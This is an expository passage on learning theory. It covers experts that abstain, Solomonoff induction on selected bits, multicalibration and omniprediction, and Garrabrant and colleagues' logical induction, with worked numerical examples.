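The regret bounds so far compare the universal agent with rivals that forecast every outcome, which excludes a mathematician with no opinion about elections. If we made her answer 0.5 to every political question, her total loss would hide how good she is at mathematics. In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997) extended the theory of mixtures to experts that can abstain. They call an expert awake in the rounds where it makes a forecast and asleep in the others. One of their examples is a program that sorts news articles by topic. The vocabulary may contain about 100,000 words, and any one article lacks most of them, so each word gets its own specialist, which makes a forecast only when that word appears.

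### Counting silence as agreement

One way to derive their method is to count an abstaining expert as agreeing with the combined forecast. This sounds circular, because the combined forecast then depends on itself, but the equation is easy to solve. Suppose that all the weights add up to 1, that the awake experts have a total weight of W, and that p is the combined probability of "yes". Then

p = (sum of weight × forecast over the awake experts) + (1 − W) × p.

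Moving the last term to the left and dividing by W gives

p = (sum of weight × forecast over the awake experts) ÷ W.

The combined forecast is therefore the weighted average of forecasts from only those experts who make one. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) uses the same method to combine temperature forecasts.

The usual update leaves an abstaining expert's weight unchanged, because we count it as having given the outcome the combined probability.

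The regret bound follows almost immediately. Once we fill every silence with the combined forecast, each expert has a forecast for every round, and the ordinary mixture bound applies. In the rounds where expert i abstained, its loss equals the combined loss, so those rounds cancel. What remains is

combined loss on i's own rounds − i's loss on those rounds ≤ −log₂ w(i),

where w(i) is the expert's starting weight. The bound holds even if an adversary decides who is awake. Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, derive it for a family of losses that also includes squared error.

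### Six questions for three specialists

Suppose a mathematician, a neural network researcher and a political scientist each start with a weight of 1/3. They face six yes-or-no questions, and each answers only the ones they know something about.

| Question | Mathematician | Network researcher | Political scientist | Combined | Answer | Combined loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Will a new proof about training pass a formal check? | 0.9 | 0.6 | – | 0.75 | yes | 0.42 |
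| 2. Will a larger network beat the record on a test? | – | 0.8 | – | 0.80 | yes | 0.32 |
| 3. Will a bill on AI testing pass? | – | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | yes | 0.82 |
| 4. Will a method with a proven guarantee work in an experiment? | 0.8 | 0.3 | – | 0.64 | no | 1.47 |
| 5. Will the governing coalition last the year? | – | – | 0.6 | 0.60 | no | 1.32 |
| 6. Will a company meet a new legal standard for verified software? | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.74 | yes | 0.44 |

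After the first question, the mathematician's weight rises to 1/3 × 0.9 ÷ 0.75, or 0.40, and the network researcher's falls to 0.27. The political scientist's weight stays at 0.33. After all six questions, the weights are 0.15 for the mathematician, 0.35 for the network researcher and 0.50 for the political scientist.

On the political scientist's three questions, the combined forecasts lost 2.58 bits and she lost 1.99, so the regret against her is 0.59 bits. The regret is 0.06 bits against the network researcher and −1.15 against the mathematician, who lost heavily on the fourth question. All three are below the bound of 1.58 bits.

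The example also shows a weakness of the method. On the second and fifth questions only one specialist answered, so the combined forecast copied that answer, and would have done so however bad the specialist's record was. Adding a fourth expert that always gives 0.5 solves this, because a specialist with a bad record then has little influence even when no other specialist answers. With equal weights, the bound rises only to 2 bits.

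The other weakness is that each specialist has only one weight. The mathematician was right about the proof but wrong about the experiment, and that mistake will reduce her influence on later questions about proofs. We can avoid this by treating her as two specialists, one for proofs and one for experiments.

Splitting experts like this can also save a lot of computation. Suppose there are ten weather forecasters, and the best one may be different each month. There are a trillion ways to choose one forecaster for each month of the year, and an ordinary mixture would need one expert for each way. With abstention, 120 specialists are enough, each copying one forecaster in one month. Only ten are awake in any month, and they start it with equal weights, so the regret for that month is at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The regret for the year is at most 39.9 bits, the same bound as for a mixture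 of a trillion experts. Freund and colleagues use this idea to replace very large sets of experts, including sets in which the best expert changes at unknown times.

### A pattern in every second bit

Solomonoff induction has more difficulty with partial knowledge. Consider a sequence such as 00 11 00 00 11, in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. A small mixture can easily learn this pattern if it includes an expert that forecasts only the even bits and always predicts a copy. If that expert has a starting weight of 2^(−20), the mixture loses at most 20 bits in total on the even bits.

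Solomonoff's M is a mixture of predictors that forecast every bit, so the copying rule must also forecast the odd bits. If it gives them a probability of 0.5, dominance limits only M's total loss on all the bits. M might predict some odd bits better than that, and it could then lose as much on the even bits as it gained on the odd ones without violating the bound. If the rule instead used M's own forecasts for the odd bits, the losses there would cancel, as they do for abstaining experts. But M's forecasts are only limit computable, so M isn't guaranteed to dominate the resulting predictor.

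Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that M can fail. For some choices of the odd bits, the probability M gives to the correct even bit never converges to 1. The proof's construction of the odd bits relies on M giving some probability to programs that stop printing.

The construction starts with a number n and an empty string. We approximate M from below and watch its values on the string's two one-bit extensions. As soon as one of these values exceeds 2^(−n), we add the other bit to our string and continue. Each step rules out a string with a value above 2^(−n), and the values of the ruled-out strings sum to at most 1, so the string stops growing after fewer than 2^n steps. After that, neither extension's value ever exceeds 2^(−n).

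M gives the string itself a much larger value, because a short program can carry out the whole procedure given only n. That value is at least 1/n², ignoring constants. For n = 30, this bound is 1/900, while the two extensions together have a value of at most 2^(−29). M therefore assigns a probability of less than two in a million to another bit following, and the remaining probability to the sequence ending there.

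To make a sequence that continues past each string, Lattimore and colleagues join many of these strings together, choosing each so that the earlier ones make little difference, and then write every bit twice. A program that printed the original string and got stuck now has a counterpart that gets stuck after printing a bit at an odd position, before printing its copy. At infinitely many even positions, M therefore gives at least some fixed probability to the copy never appearing.

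Normalising M, which means dividing its probabilities for 0 and 1 by their sum, solves the problem. Lattimore and colleagues consider any program that, after each history, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the program makes infinitely many predictions and all of them are right, the normalised probability of the predicted bit converges to 1, however irregular the other bits are.

The probability of a wrong even bit shrinks to zero. A checker can detect exactly where a program that prints such a bit breaks the rule, so we can treat each of these programs as a description of one finite string that ends at the error. The combined weight of these descriptions becomes negligible compared with the weight of the programs that print the true sequence so far and may continue it.

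The last step of this proof relies on a result that Lattimore and colleagues knew only from private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, found no public version of it, but they prove convergence another way and also show how fast it is. If a k-bit program can check the pattern, the normalised predictor's squared errors on the predicted bits add up to at most a constant times k⁴ × 2^(2k). For a 20-bit program, this is about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ times the constant. They don't know whether the total is ever that large.

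A better bound holds for classification, where the sequence alternates between inputs and labels and only the labels follow a rule. One example is learning to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but any realistic source of films would take a very long program to describe, so Solomonoff's original bound is of little use. If the rule has a k-bit program that meets a fixed time limit, the squared errors on the labels add up to at most a constant times k³ × (log k)⁴. For a 20-bit program, this limit is about 2.8 million times the constant.

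Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the length of the rule limits the sum of the unsquared errors. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that this sum can grow without limit, though very slowly, even when every label is 0. An abstaining expert with a weight of 2^(−20) is easier to match, because the mixture's errors against it add up to at most 13.9. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also think that the unnormalised predictor fails for some definitions of M but not for all.

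### Models that leave some things open

The copying rule is an incomplete model, a hypothesis that constrains some outcomes and leaves the rest unconstrained. Other incomplete models give only a range of probabilities. For example, a forecaster might hold that the chance of rain is at least 0.7 whenever the air pressure is falling, and have no view about other days.

Kusum proves that the predictor based on a reflective oracle learns such models. In her version, a program calculates a lower and an upper limit for the probability that the next bit is 1. Where the model makes no prediction, the limits are 0 and 1. She constructs a rival that copies the predictor's forecast if it is within the limits and otherwise moves it to the nearer limit.

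Where the model makes no forecast, Kusum's rival uses the predictor's own, so their losses there cancel, as they do for an abstaining expert. M may fail to dominate such a rival, but the reflective predictor dominates every rival that a program can calculate from the predictor's forecasts. The rival's total loss is therefore lower than the reflective predictor's by at most the length of the model's description plus a constant.

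Suppose the model about air pressure is correct and the predictor gives rain a probability of 0.5 on a day when the pressure is falling. The rival gives 0.7. If the true chance is 0.7, the rival gains about 0.12 bits on average, and if the true chance is higher, it gains more. If the model takes 100 bits to describe, there can be only about 840 such days on average, leaving out the constant. In general, if K is the description length of the limits, Kusum's theorem states that

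expected total squared distance outside the limits ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × (K + a constant).

This bound has the same form as Solomonoff's bound for a computable source, but the source does not have to be computable. The bound holds under every probability law that respects the limits, and the forecasts approach the permitted range with probability 1.

Probabilistic rules are the special case in which the two limits are equal. If a rule gives the correct probability of each label, say 0.7 for one kind of input and 0.2 for another, the predictor's forecasts converge to those probabilities even if no program could generate the inputs. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the normalised version of M can learn such rules. Kusum answers the question only for the reflective predictor, and it is still open for M.

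Kusum took the idea of incomplete models from Vanessa Kosoy, who defined them more generally as convex sets of probability distributions (sets that contain every mixture of their members). Kosoy constructed a forecaster that learns any correct model on a suitable infinite list. Kusum's models are more restricted, but her theorem limits the total error and applies to a form of Solomonoff induction.

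### Forecasts for every group and every purpose

An abstaining expert chooses the questions on which we compare it with the universal agent. We can also choose groups of cases in advance and require the agent's forecasts to be right on average in each group. Suppose half of all bills in a parliament are budget bills, which pass 90 per cent of the time, and the other half pass 30 per cent. A predictor that gives every bill a probability of 0.6 is calibrated, because 60 per cent of all bills pass, but a specialist in budget bills would give those bills a probability of 0.9.

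A predictor is multicalibrated for a list of groups if it is calibrated within each of them. If the list includes budget bills, a constant forecast of 0.6 fails, because 90 per cent of those bills pass. The usual measure of the error multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of all cases and takes the largest result. Budget bills have a gap of 0.3 and make up half of all cases, which gives 0.15.

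With suitable groups, a multicalibrated predictor matches specialists directly. Suppose a specialist gives some bills a probability of 0.9, and we make those bills a group. Multicalibration means that 80 per cent of the bills in this group to which our predictor gives 0.8 pass, so replacing our forecast for them with the specialist's would increase the average log loss. It would also increase the average squared error, and it could not reduce the average of any other proper loss, meaning one for which the true frequency is always a best forecast. If we make a group for each forecast the specialist gives, our predictor does at least as well as the specialist under all these losses.

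The main cost is the number of examples needed to learn such a predictor. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, prove that for G groups and an error of at most ε, it is enough to have about

(1/ε + ln G) ÷ ε²

independent examples, leaving out constants and further logarithmic factors. For an error of 0.01 and 1,000 groups, this is about 1.07 million. A million groups would need only about 1.14 million, so extra groups are cheap, but halving the error takes about eight times as many examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) had already shown that no method can improve on this dependence on ε by more than logarithmic factors.

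Earlier methods that needed so few examples produced randomised predictors, which can give different forecasts for two identical cases. Noarov and Roth use a small example to show why removing the randomness is hard. There are two equally common kinds of case, one where the answer is always "no" and one where it is always "yes". For a "no" case, the predictor puts the chance of "yes" at 1/3 two times out of three, and at 2/3 the rest of the time. For a "yes" case it does the reverse. The answer is then "yes" a third of the time when the forecast is 1/3, and two thirds of the time when it is 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But if we fix one of the two forecasts for each kind of case, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

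The method uses the examples to set the range of forecasts the predictor may make for each type of case. The range is narrow for common types and runs from 0 to 1 for rare ones. A randomised predictor learns within these ranges, and the method then permanently fixes its random choices. This adds little error, because forecasts for common cases could vary only slightly and each rare case has little effect on the total. Converted to the same measure, the best previous method without randomness needed about 1/ε⁶ examples for an error of ε, or a trillion for an error of 0.01.

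An omnipredictor is meant for a more limited purpose, which is to make forecasts that users with different losses can each adjust with a simple rule to do nearly as well as the best member of a chosen class. For example, one person might take an umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds 0.1, and another might cancel a concert when it exceeds 0.5. Both can use the same forecast without training a separate predictor for each decision.

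Omniprediction needs fewer examples than multicalibration. Noarov and Roth's bound is about (ln C + ln(1/ε)) ÷ ε², where C is the number of tests that represent the losses and the chosen class. For 1,000 tests and an error of 0.01, this is about 115,000 examples, roughly a tenth of the number for multicalibration. According to *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025), even the weaker requirement that a predictor be calibrated overall and unbiased in each group is strictly harder to achieve than omniprediction.

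The difference also appears when outcomes arrive one at a time and an adversary may choose them. The total error of an omnipredictor can grow like the square root of the number of rounds T. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) reports that the best possible rate for multicalibration is T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, these rates are 1,000 and 10,000, leaving out constants. The paper also shows that even estimating a predictor's multicalibration error can be computationally intractable, including for classes whose best-fitting member a program can find quickly.

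For sequences, Chernov and Vovk had found that competing with experts that use different losses weakens the learner's guarantee surprisingly little. Each expert's own loss can be used to score both that expert and the learner, as long as the loss is proper and belongs to the family they study. When the learner competes with 1,000 experts under both log loss and squared error, its bound for log loss rises only from 10 bits to 11.

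### When two specialists each know half

All these guarantees compare the universal agent with one specialist at a time, which can leave out most of what the specialists know together. Suppose exactly one of two safety methods, A and B, works. A neural network researcher knows which one works, a political scientist knows which one a new law will require, and each considers the other's fact a coin toss. Each specialist alone therefore gives a probability of one half that the law will require the method that fails, although their combined knowledge is enough to answer the question.

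We can write the researcher's fact as a bit a and the political scientist's as a bit b, with 0 for method A and 1 for method B. The answer is "yes" exactly when a and b differ. Each specialist gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, and so does any weighted average of their forecasts. The combined forecast therefore has no regret against either specialist. But it loses one bit on every question of this kind, while someone who knew both facts would lose nothing.

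Multicalibration does not help if each group is defined by what one specialist knows. Half the cases where a is 1 have the answer "yes", and so do half the cases where a is 0, where b is 1, and where b is 0. A constant forecast of 0.5 is therefore calibrated in all four groups. To rule out this forecast, the list would have to include a group such as "a is 1 and b is 0", and neither specialist can tell which cases belong to it.

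The specialists could try to learn from each other by exchanging forecasts. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same probabilities must have equal forecasts once those forecasts are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that if the possible evidence is finite, two such people who keep announcing their updated forecasts will agree after finitely many announcements. But the forecast they agree on can differ from the one they would reach by sharing their evidence.

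With the two bits, for example, the researcher would announce 0.5 whether a was 0 or 1, so the political scientist learns nothing from the announcement, and the researcher learns nothing from her reply. They agree from the start and can repeat 0.5 forever.

The exchange would work for a different question, such as whether a and b are both 1. The researcher would announce 0.5 if a is 1 and 0 if a is 0. The political scientist could work out a from this number, and since she already knows b, she could answer with certainty.

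A small change in the probabilities can also make the forecasts informative. Suppose everyone knows that method B works with probability 0.51. In the original question, the political scientist then announces 0.51 if the law requires method A and 0.49 if it requires B, so the researcher can work out b and settle the question. But if the political scientist rounds her forecast to one decimal place, she announces 0.5 in both cases, and the researcher can't work out b. Exchanging forecasts can therefore fail in practice even when exact forecasts would settle the question.

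Noarov and Roth list agreement and information aggregation among the uses of multicalibration. The algorithms for these uses need relatively little computation, but they still have to extract the information from what the participants announce. In the example with the two bits, the obvious solution is to ask different questions. If the researcher forecasts whether B works and the political scientist forecasts whether the law will require B, the universal agent can combine their answers.

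However, somebody has to know which smaller questions to ask. If the universal agent can see the specialists' evidence, it can add experts that combine several pieces of it. With 1,000 specialists who each know one bit, there are 499,500 pairs, and a mixture with an equally weighted expert for each pair has a regret of at most about 19 bits. If the answer depends on ten of the bits, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten. With one expert for each set, the regret bound is still only about 78 bits, but no computer could run that many experts.

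## Competing with mathematicians on unproved statements

A mathematician may know more than her colleagues with no more evidence than they have, because she has worked out more of the consequences of axioms they all accept. Ordinary probability theory can't describe this advantage because it gives every theorem a probability of 1 from the start.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Suppose the claim is true. It then follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of the digit, even without having calculated it. A coin under a cup is different, because thinking cannot show which side is up, and Bayes's rule describes how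 to update after looking.

Any two agents that obey these laws have a log loss of zero on every theorem, so neither can be better at mathematics than the other. Real mathematicians break the laws whenever they are unsure of a conjecture. The usual argument against breaking them is that a bookmaker could offer the person who does so a set of bets on which that person is certain to lose money. But the bookmaker may only need to know one mathematical fact that the victim does not. If someone charges 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7, a bookmaker who has calculated that it is 7 gains 90 cents on each bet without any risk. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore ask for protection only against bettors with limited computing power.

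### Prices, proofs and traders

"Logical Induction" is about sentences in a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The language can also express claims about what a program will output. Each day a reasoner announces a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, which we can read as the probability that the sentence is true. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at the announced prices.

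Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems. By day n, for example, it might have found every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner must set good prices well before the proofs arrive.

A trader is a program that places orders each day in response to the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes to work out its strategy for day n is at most some fixed power of n. Its orders must depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

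A trader may hold many shares in sentences that nobody has proved or disproved. We therefore value its holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that obeys the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with what the process has proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A sequence of prices that meets it is called a logical inductor.

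Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the process proves the sentence, the trader's possible loss stops growing and the trader gains 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market.

A trader can even gain from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms imply that at least one of two sentences is true but don't settle which. A trader spends 5 dollars on ten shares of one at 20 cents each and ten of the other at 30 cents each. Once the process proves that at least one is true, the shares are together worth at least 10 dollars under every consistent assignment.

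### A price that is too low

Suppose a trader finds an efficient rule that picks out sentences priced at 0.40, and the process later proves 60 per cent of them and refutes the rest. Each share costs 40 cents and pays 60 cents on average, so the trader gains an average of 20 cents a share.

This average gain counts as exploitation only if the possible losses are also limited. If the trader buys one share a day and each result takes 50 days, it holds about 50 unsettled shares. One consistent assignment may make all the underlying statements false, in which case the trader loses 20 dollars. If the delays keep growing, so does the possible loss. A careful trader waits for each result before buying again, and spends only a fraction of its money each time so that a run of refutations can't ruin it.

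The table shows what happens to a trader if it starts with one dollar and spends the fraction that makes its money grow fastest, and if exactly 60 of 100 sentences turn out to be true.

| Price | Average gain per share | Fraction of money spent each time | Money after 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 cents | 33% | 3,325 dollars |
| 0.50 | 10 cents | 20% | 7.49 dollars |
| 0.55 | 5 cents | 11% | 1.66 dollars |
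| 0.60 | nothing | none | 1 dollar |

At any fixed price below 0.60, the trader's money would grow without limit, although the trader never risks more than its first dollar. A logical inductor therefore can't keep the price below 0.60. It can't keep the price above 0.60 either, because another trader would profit by selling.

The trader's money doubles for every bit by which the market's total log loss on these sentences exceeds that of a forecaster who always gives 0.60. At a price of 0.40, the difference is about 0.117 bits per sentence, or 11.7 bits after 100 sentences, so the trader's money grows by a factor of about 2^11.7, or 3,325.

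### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by describing an algorithm that simulates the traders and then chooses prices at which they can't profit.

The algorithm first needs a list of all efficiently computable traders. It pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, and a program that fails to produce a valid strategy within its limit places no orders that day. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to decide which programs are efficient, a problem no program can solve in general.

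The next step caps each trader's losses. The algorithm includes a copy of each trader with a budget of one dollar, another with two dollars, and so on. If an order could make a copy lose more than its budget under some consistent assignment, the algorithm scales the order down. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so some budget is large enough to leave its orders unchanged.

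The algorithm then adds all the orders together, giving the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b). Trader k starts trading on day k. With these weights, the copies together can never lose more than 2 dollars.

Finally, the algorithm has to find prices for the day. This is difficult because the orders depend on the prices, which depend on the orders. The proof considers a rule that adjusts every price at once:

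new price = old price + number of shares ordered at the old price,

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. A purchase raises the price and a sale, which counts as a negative order, lowers it. We can think of a list of m prices as a point in an m-dimensional cube. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any continuous rule that moves points around within such a cube leaves at least one point where it was. Since the orders depend continuously on the prices, some list of prices stays the same under the adjustment.

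For example, suppose the traders' combined order for one sentence is 10 × (0.6 − p) shares at price p. Together they buy below 0.6 and sell above it, so the fixed point is 0.6, where they order nothing. In general, at a fixed point the traders either order no shares of a sentence, buy at a price of $1, or sell at a price of $0. Neither trade can make money, since a share is always worth between $0 and $1.

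Traders' orders must vary continuously with prices to guarantee a fixed point. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5, and a trader buys one share if the price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. The price adjustment then moves every price below 0.5 up to 1 and every other price down to 0, so there is no fixed point. If the trader instead shifts gradually from buying to selling around 0.5, the price can settle where the trader orders nothing.

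An exact fixed point may not be a fraction, so the algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the combined order for day n can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars under any assignment. The total gain over all days is then less than one dollar. But if one trader had unlimited gains, the combined orders would too, because the other traders can lose at most 2 dollars in total. So no trader on the list can exploit the market.

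The same argument limits how much each trader can win. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars gains at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, which is 6,144 dollars for trader 10 with a one-dollar budget. If this trader used the strategy in the table and the price stayed at 0.40, it would pass the limit after about 108 sentences, so the price has to move before then. The market's log-loss regret against this trader's forecasts is at most about 12.6 bits, much like the regret of a mixture against an expert with a small starting weight.

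As with Leshem's master, a program with a long description may come so late in the list that it has no effect for an impractically long time.

### Recognising patterns before the proofs arrive

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. We can prove it for any single input by running the program, but each run takes far longer than the one before. The price on day n of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" still tends to 1 as n grows. If the price kept falling below, say, 0.99, a trader could buy a share each time it did, wait for the run to finish, and repeat. The trader would gain at least one cent each time and never risk more than a dollar.

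The same holds for every sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy's view of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced remarkable formulas, often without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had reason to trust the next one before he could prove it. A logical inductor therefore eventually catches up with a specialist whose method always produces theorems, even if she can't explain why the method works.

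Some sequences of claims have only a statistical pattern. An example is a sequence of claims that certain digits of π are 7, where the positions grow so fast that nobody can calculate the digits in time. If no efficient method available to traders can pick out a group of these digits in which 7 appears more or less often than one time in ten, the price of each claim tends to 0.10. It stays there until the digit has been calculated, then moves to 0 or 1.

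Logical relations between sentences also affect their prices before anyone has proved or disproved the sentences. Suppose a sequence consists of sets of three sentences, and exactly one sentence in each set is true, but nobody knows which. As the sequence continues, the total price of each new set approaches $1, even while the individual prices move with new information. If the total were $0.90, a trader could buy one share of each sentence and be sure of gaining 10 cents.

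### Calibration and its limits

Logical inductors are calibrated in a qualified sense. For a sequence of sentences that the deductive process will eventually prove or refute, the guarantee concerns the proportion of true sentences among those assigned a probability near 0.80. If this proportion converges, its limit is near 0.80. If it doesn't converge, it still returns near 0.80 infinitely often, but it may be far from 0.80 most of the time.

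Garrabrant and colleagues show how this can happen by arranging sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster are true if a certain remote digit of π is even, and false if it is odd. Without a way to predict the digit, the right price for each sentence is 0.50. But each cluster, once complete, makes up at least 90 per cent of all the sentences so far, and its sentences are either all true or all false. Prices of 0.50 therefore look very inaccurate whenever a cluster ends, even though no efficient method could have done better.

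A stronger guarantee requires quick feedback. If an efficient program can determine each answer before the next prediction is due, the average difference between price and truth tends to zero. This holds for every group of sentences that an efficient rule can select, including rules whose choices vary continuously with the market's prices. As with multicalibration, a specialist therefore can't keep finding a type of sentence for which the prices are too high on average, but here nobody has to list the groups in advance.

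### Trust in later prices

A reasoner's later prices are forecasts it makes after working longer on the same problems. Since a program computes the prices, we can write sentences about later prices in the formal language and check what prices the reasoner assigns to those sentences today.

A logical inductor's price for a sentence tends to equal its current expectation of its own later price. Suppose today's price is 0.30 and the later price will be either 0.05 or 0.95. The inductor should then assign a probability of about 28 per cent to the later price being 0.95, because 0.28 × 0.95 + 0.72 × 0.05 is about 0.30. The inductor can expect the price to change, but it can't keep expecting changes in a particular direction.

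Another theorem implies that the reasoner treats its own high later price for a sentence as good evidence for that sentence. Roughly, the probability it assigns to the sentence, given that the later price will be above 0.95, approaches at least 0.95, even if today's price is low.

Sentences about their own later price require an exception. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price on day 100 is below 0.5. If that price is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so a reasoner would be wrong to trust its later price here. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the theorem with a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one. In a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the price of each day's sentence on that day tends to 0.5, and gets so close that no efficient trader can predict which side of 0.5 it will fall on. Reflective oracles avoid the same kind of contradiction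 by answering at random.

### What the prices settle on

The price of each sentence converges, because a trader could otherwise keep buying low and selling high forever. The limiting prices obey all the laws of probability, including the requirement that every theorem has probability 1. A reasoner who could think forever would therefore end up with the beliefs that ordinary probability theory requires from the start.

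If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, the limiting probability that a logical inductor assigns to it is strictly between 0 and 1. This lets logical inductors predict ordinary data too. We can represent each bit of a sequence with a new symbol that doesn't appear in the axioms, and let P(x) be the limiting probability that the sequence starts with x. Then P(x) ≥ C × M(x) for every x, where M is Solomonoff's mixture over all programs and C is a positive constant. P's total log loss therefore exceeds M's by at most a fixed number of bits.

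No constant works in the opposite direction, so P strictly dominates M. This is because P gives a positive probability to the set of all consistent ways to answer the questions that Peano arithmetic leaves open, and M can't. If M did, a program that flips coins would have a positive chance of printing such a set of answers, which is impossible.

P is only limit computable, so Putnam's argument still provides a limit computable rival that defeats it. P also describes prices after infinitely many days. On any actual day, the algorithm gives a price above 0 to only finitely many sentences.

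The limiting prices also depend on details of the algorithm. We can add a trader with a very large budget that buys an undecidable sentence whenever its price is below 0.70 and sells it whenever the price is above 0.70. The result is still a logical inductor, but the price converges to 0.70. We could have chosen 0.20 instead, so two logical inductors can converge to different prices for the same undecidable sentence.

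This affects some claims that mathematicians feel confident about, such as the claim that Peano arithmetic never leads to a contradiction. For any computable limit on the length of a proof, however fast the limit grows from day to day, the price of "there is no contradiction within today's limit" tends to 1. But the axioms can't prove the unrestricted claim if they are consistent, so its price stays below 1 and never fully matches the confidence of a logician who thinks she has good reasons to be certain of it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable, because no computable method can have beliefs that are consistent in the limit and also become certain of every such generalisation as its instances accumulate.

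### One conjecture on one day

None of these theorems determines the right price for a particular sentence on a particular day. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change all its prices on day 23 to zero. The same is true if we change its prices for the first billion days, just as a universal learner is still universal if we make it answer "no" for its first billion rounds.

The criterion also excludes lucky guesses only because it excludes all finite gains. The program that prints "P ≠ NP" corresponds to a trader that buys one share in that sentence. If the share costs 60 cents and pays a dollar because the sentence is true, the trader gains 40 cents once. A trader with a thousand correct answers in its code can gain at most 1,000 dollars by buying one share in each. Because these gains are limited, the market need not match either trader. But a mathematician with excellent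 grounds for a single conjecture can also make only a limited profit on it, so the criterion doesn't distinguish her from the lucky program.

Garrabrant and colleagues begin their paper with a question of this kind. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, they were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and wanted to know how much more confident they should be. Their theory ensures that no efficient method for answering many such questions can keep beating the market. It doesn't give a probability for the twin prime conjecture itself, and we couldn't use it to judge whether Scott Aaronson was right to become more optimistic about a proof of P ≠ NP in November 2026.

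The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To set the day's prices, it tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every relevant assignment of "true" and "false". If the combined order involves just 20 sentences, there are about a million assignments and, even with prices limited to whole cents, about 10⁴⁰ possible lists. The algorithm may need much finer prices. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory provides no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, and no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of their paper, presents it as only a partial solution.

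A better algorithm could reduce the running time, but it probably couldn't tell us what odds to accept on a single conjecture. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) state that no theory can do this in practice for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They settle for a theory of agents that face a long series of problems and learn to handle them well.

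### From prices to decisions

Oesterheld and colleagues' agents choose among options instead of setting prices. In each round, an agent picks one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume that there is a fact about this.

They leave out these hypothetical rewards because low regret can be a bad goal when payoffs depend on the agent's own choice. Suppose option A always pays 0.5, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in that round and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that always takes A earns 0.5 a round, but B would always have paid 1, so its regret is 0.5 a round. An agent that doesn't randomise can reduce its regret to 0.25 a round by choosing A half the time, but it then earns only 0.25 a round.

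The new criterion compares what hypotheses promise with what they deliver. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward. The agent also announces an estimate of its own reward. It has to meet two conditions:

1. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent has to test it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

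For example, suppose the agent chooses each round between a guaranteed payment x, which varies from round to round, and a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly x. The agent always receives x when it follows this recommendation, so its estimate eventually has to be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If nobody can predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same applies to promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

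The agent's estimate therefore approaches at least the larger of x and 0.5, and the first condition requires its rewards to match that estimate. It can only do this by taking the payment when x is above 0.5 and the digit when x is below 0.5, with increasingly rare exceptions. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent earns 0.625 a round on average. A specialist that always took the payment, or always took the digit, would average only 0.5.

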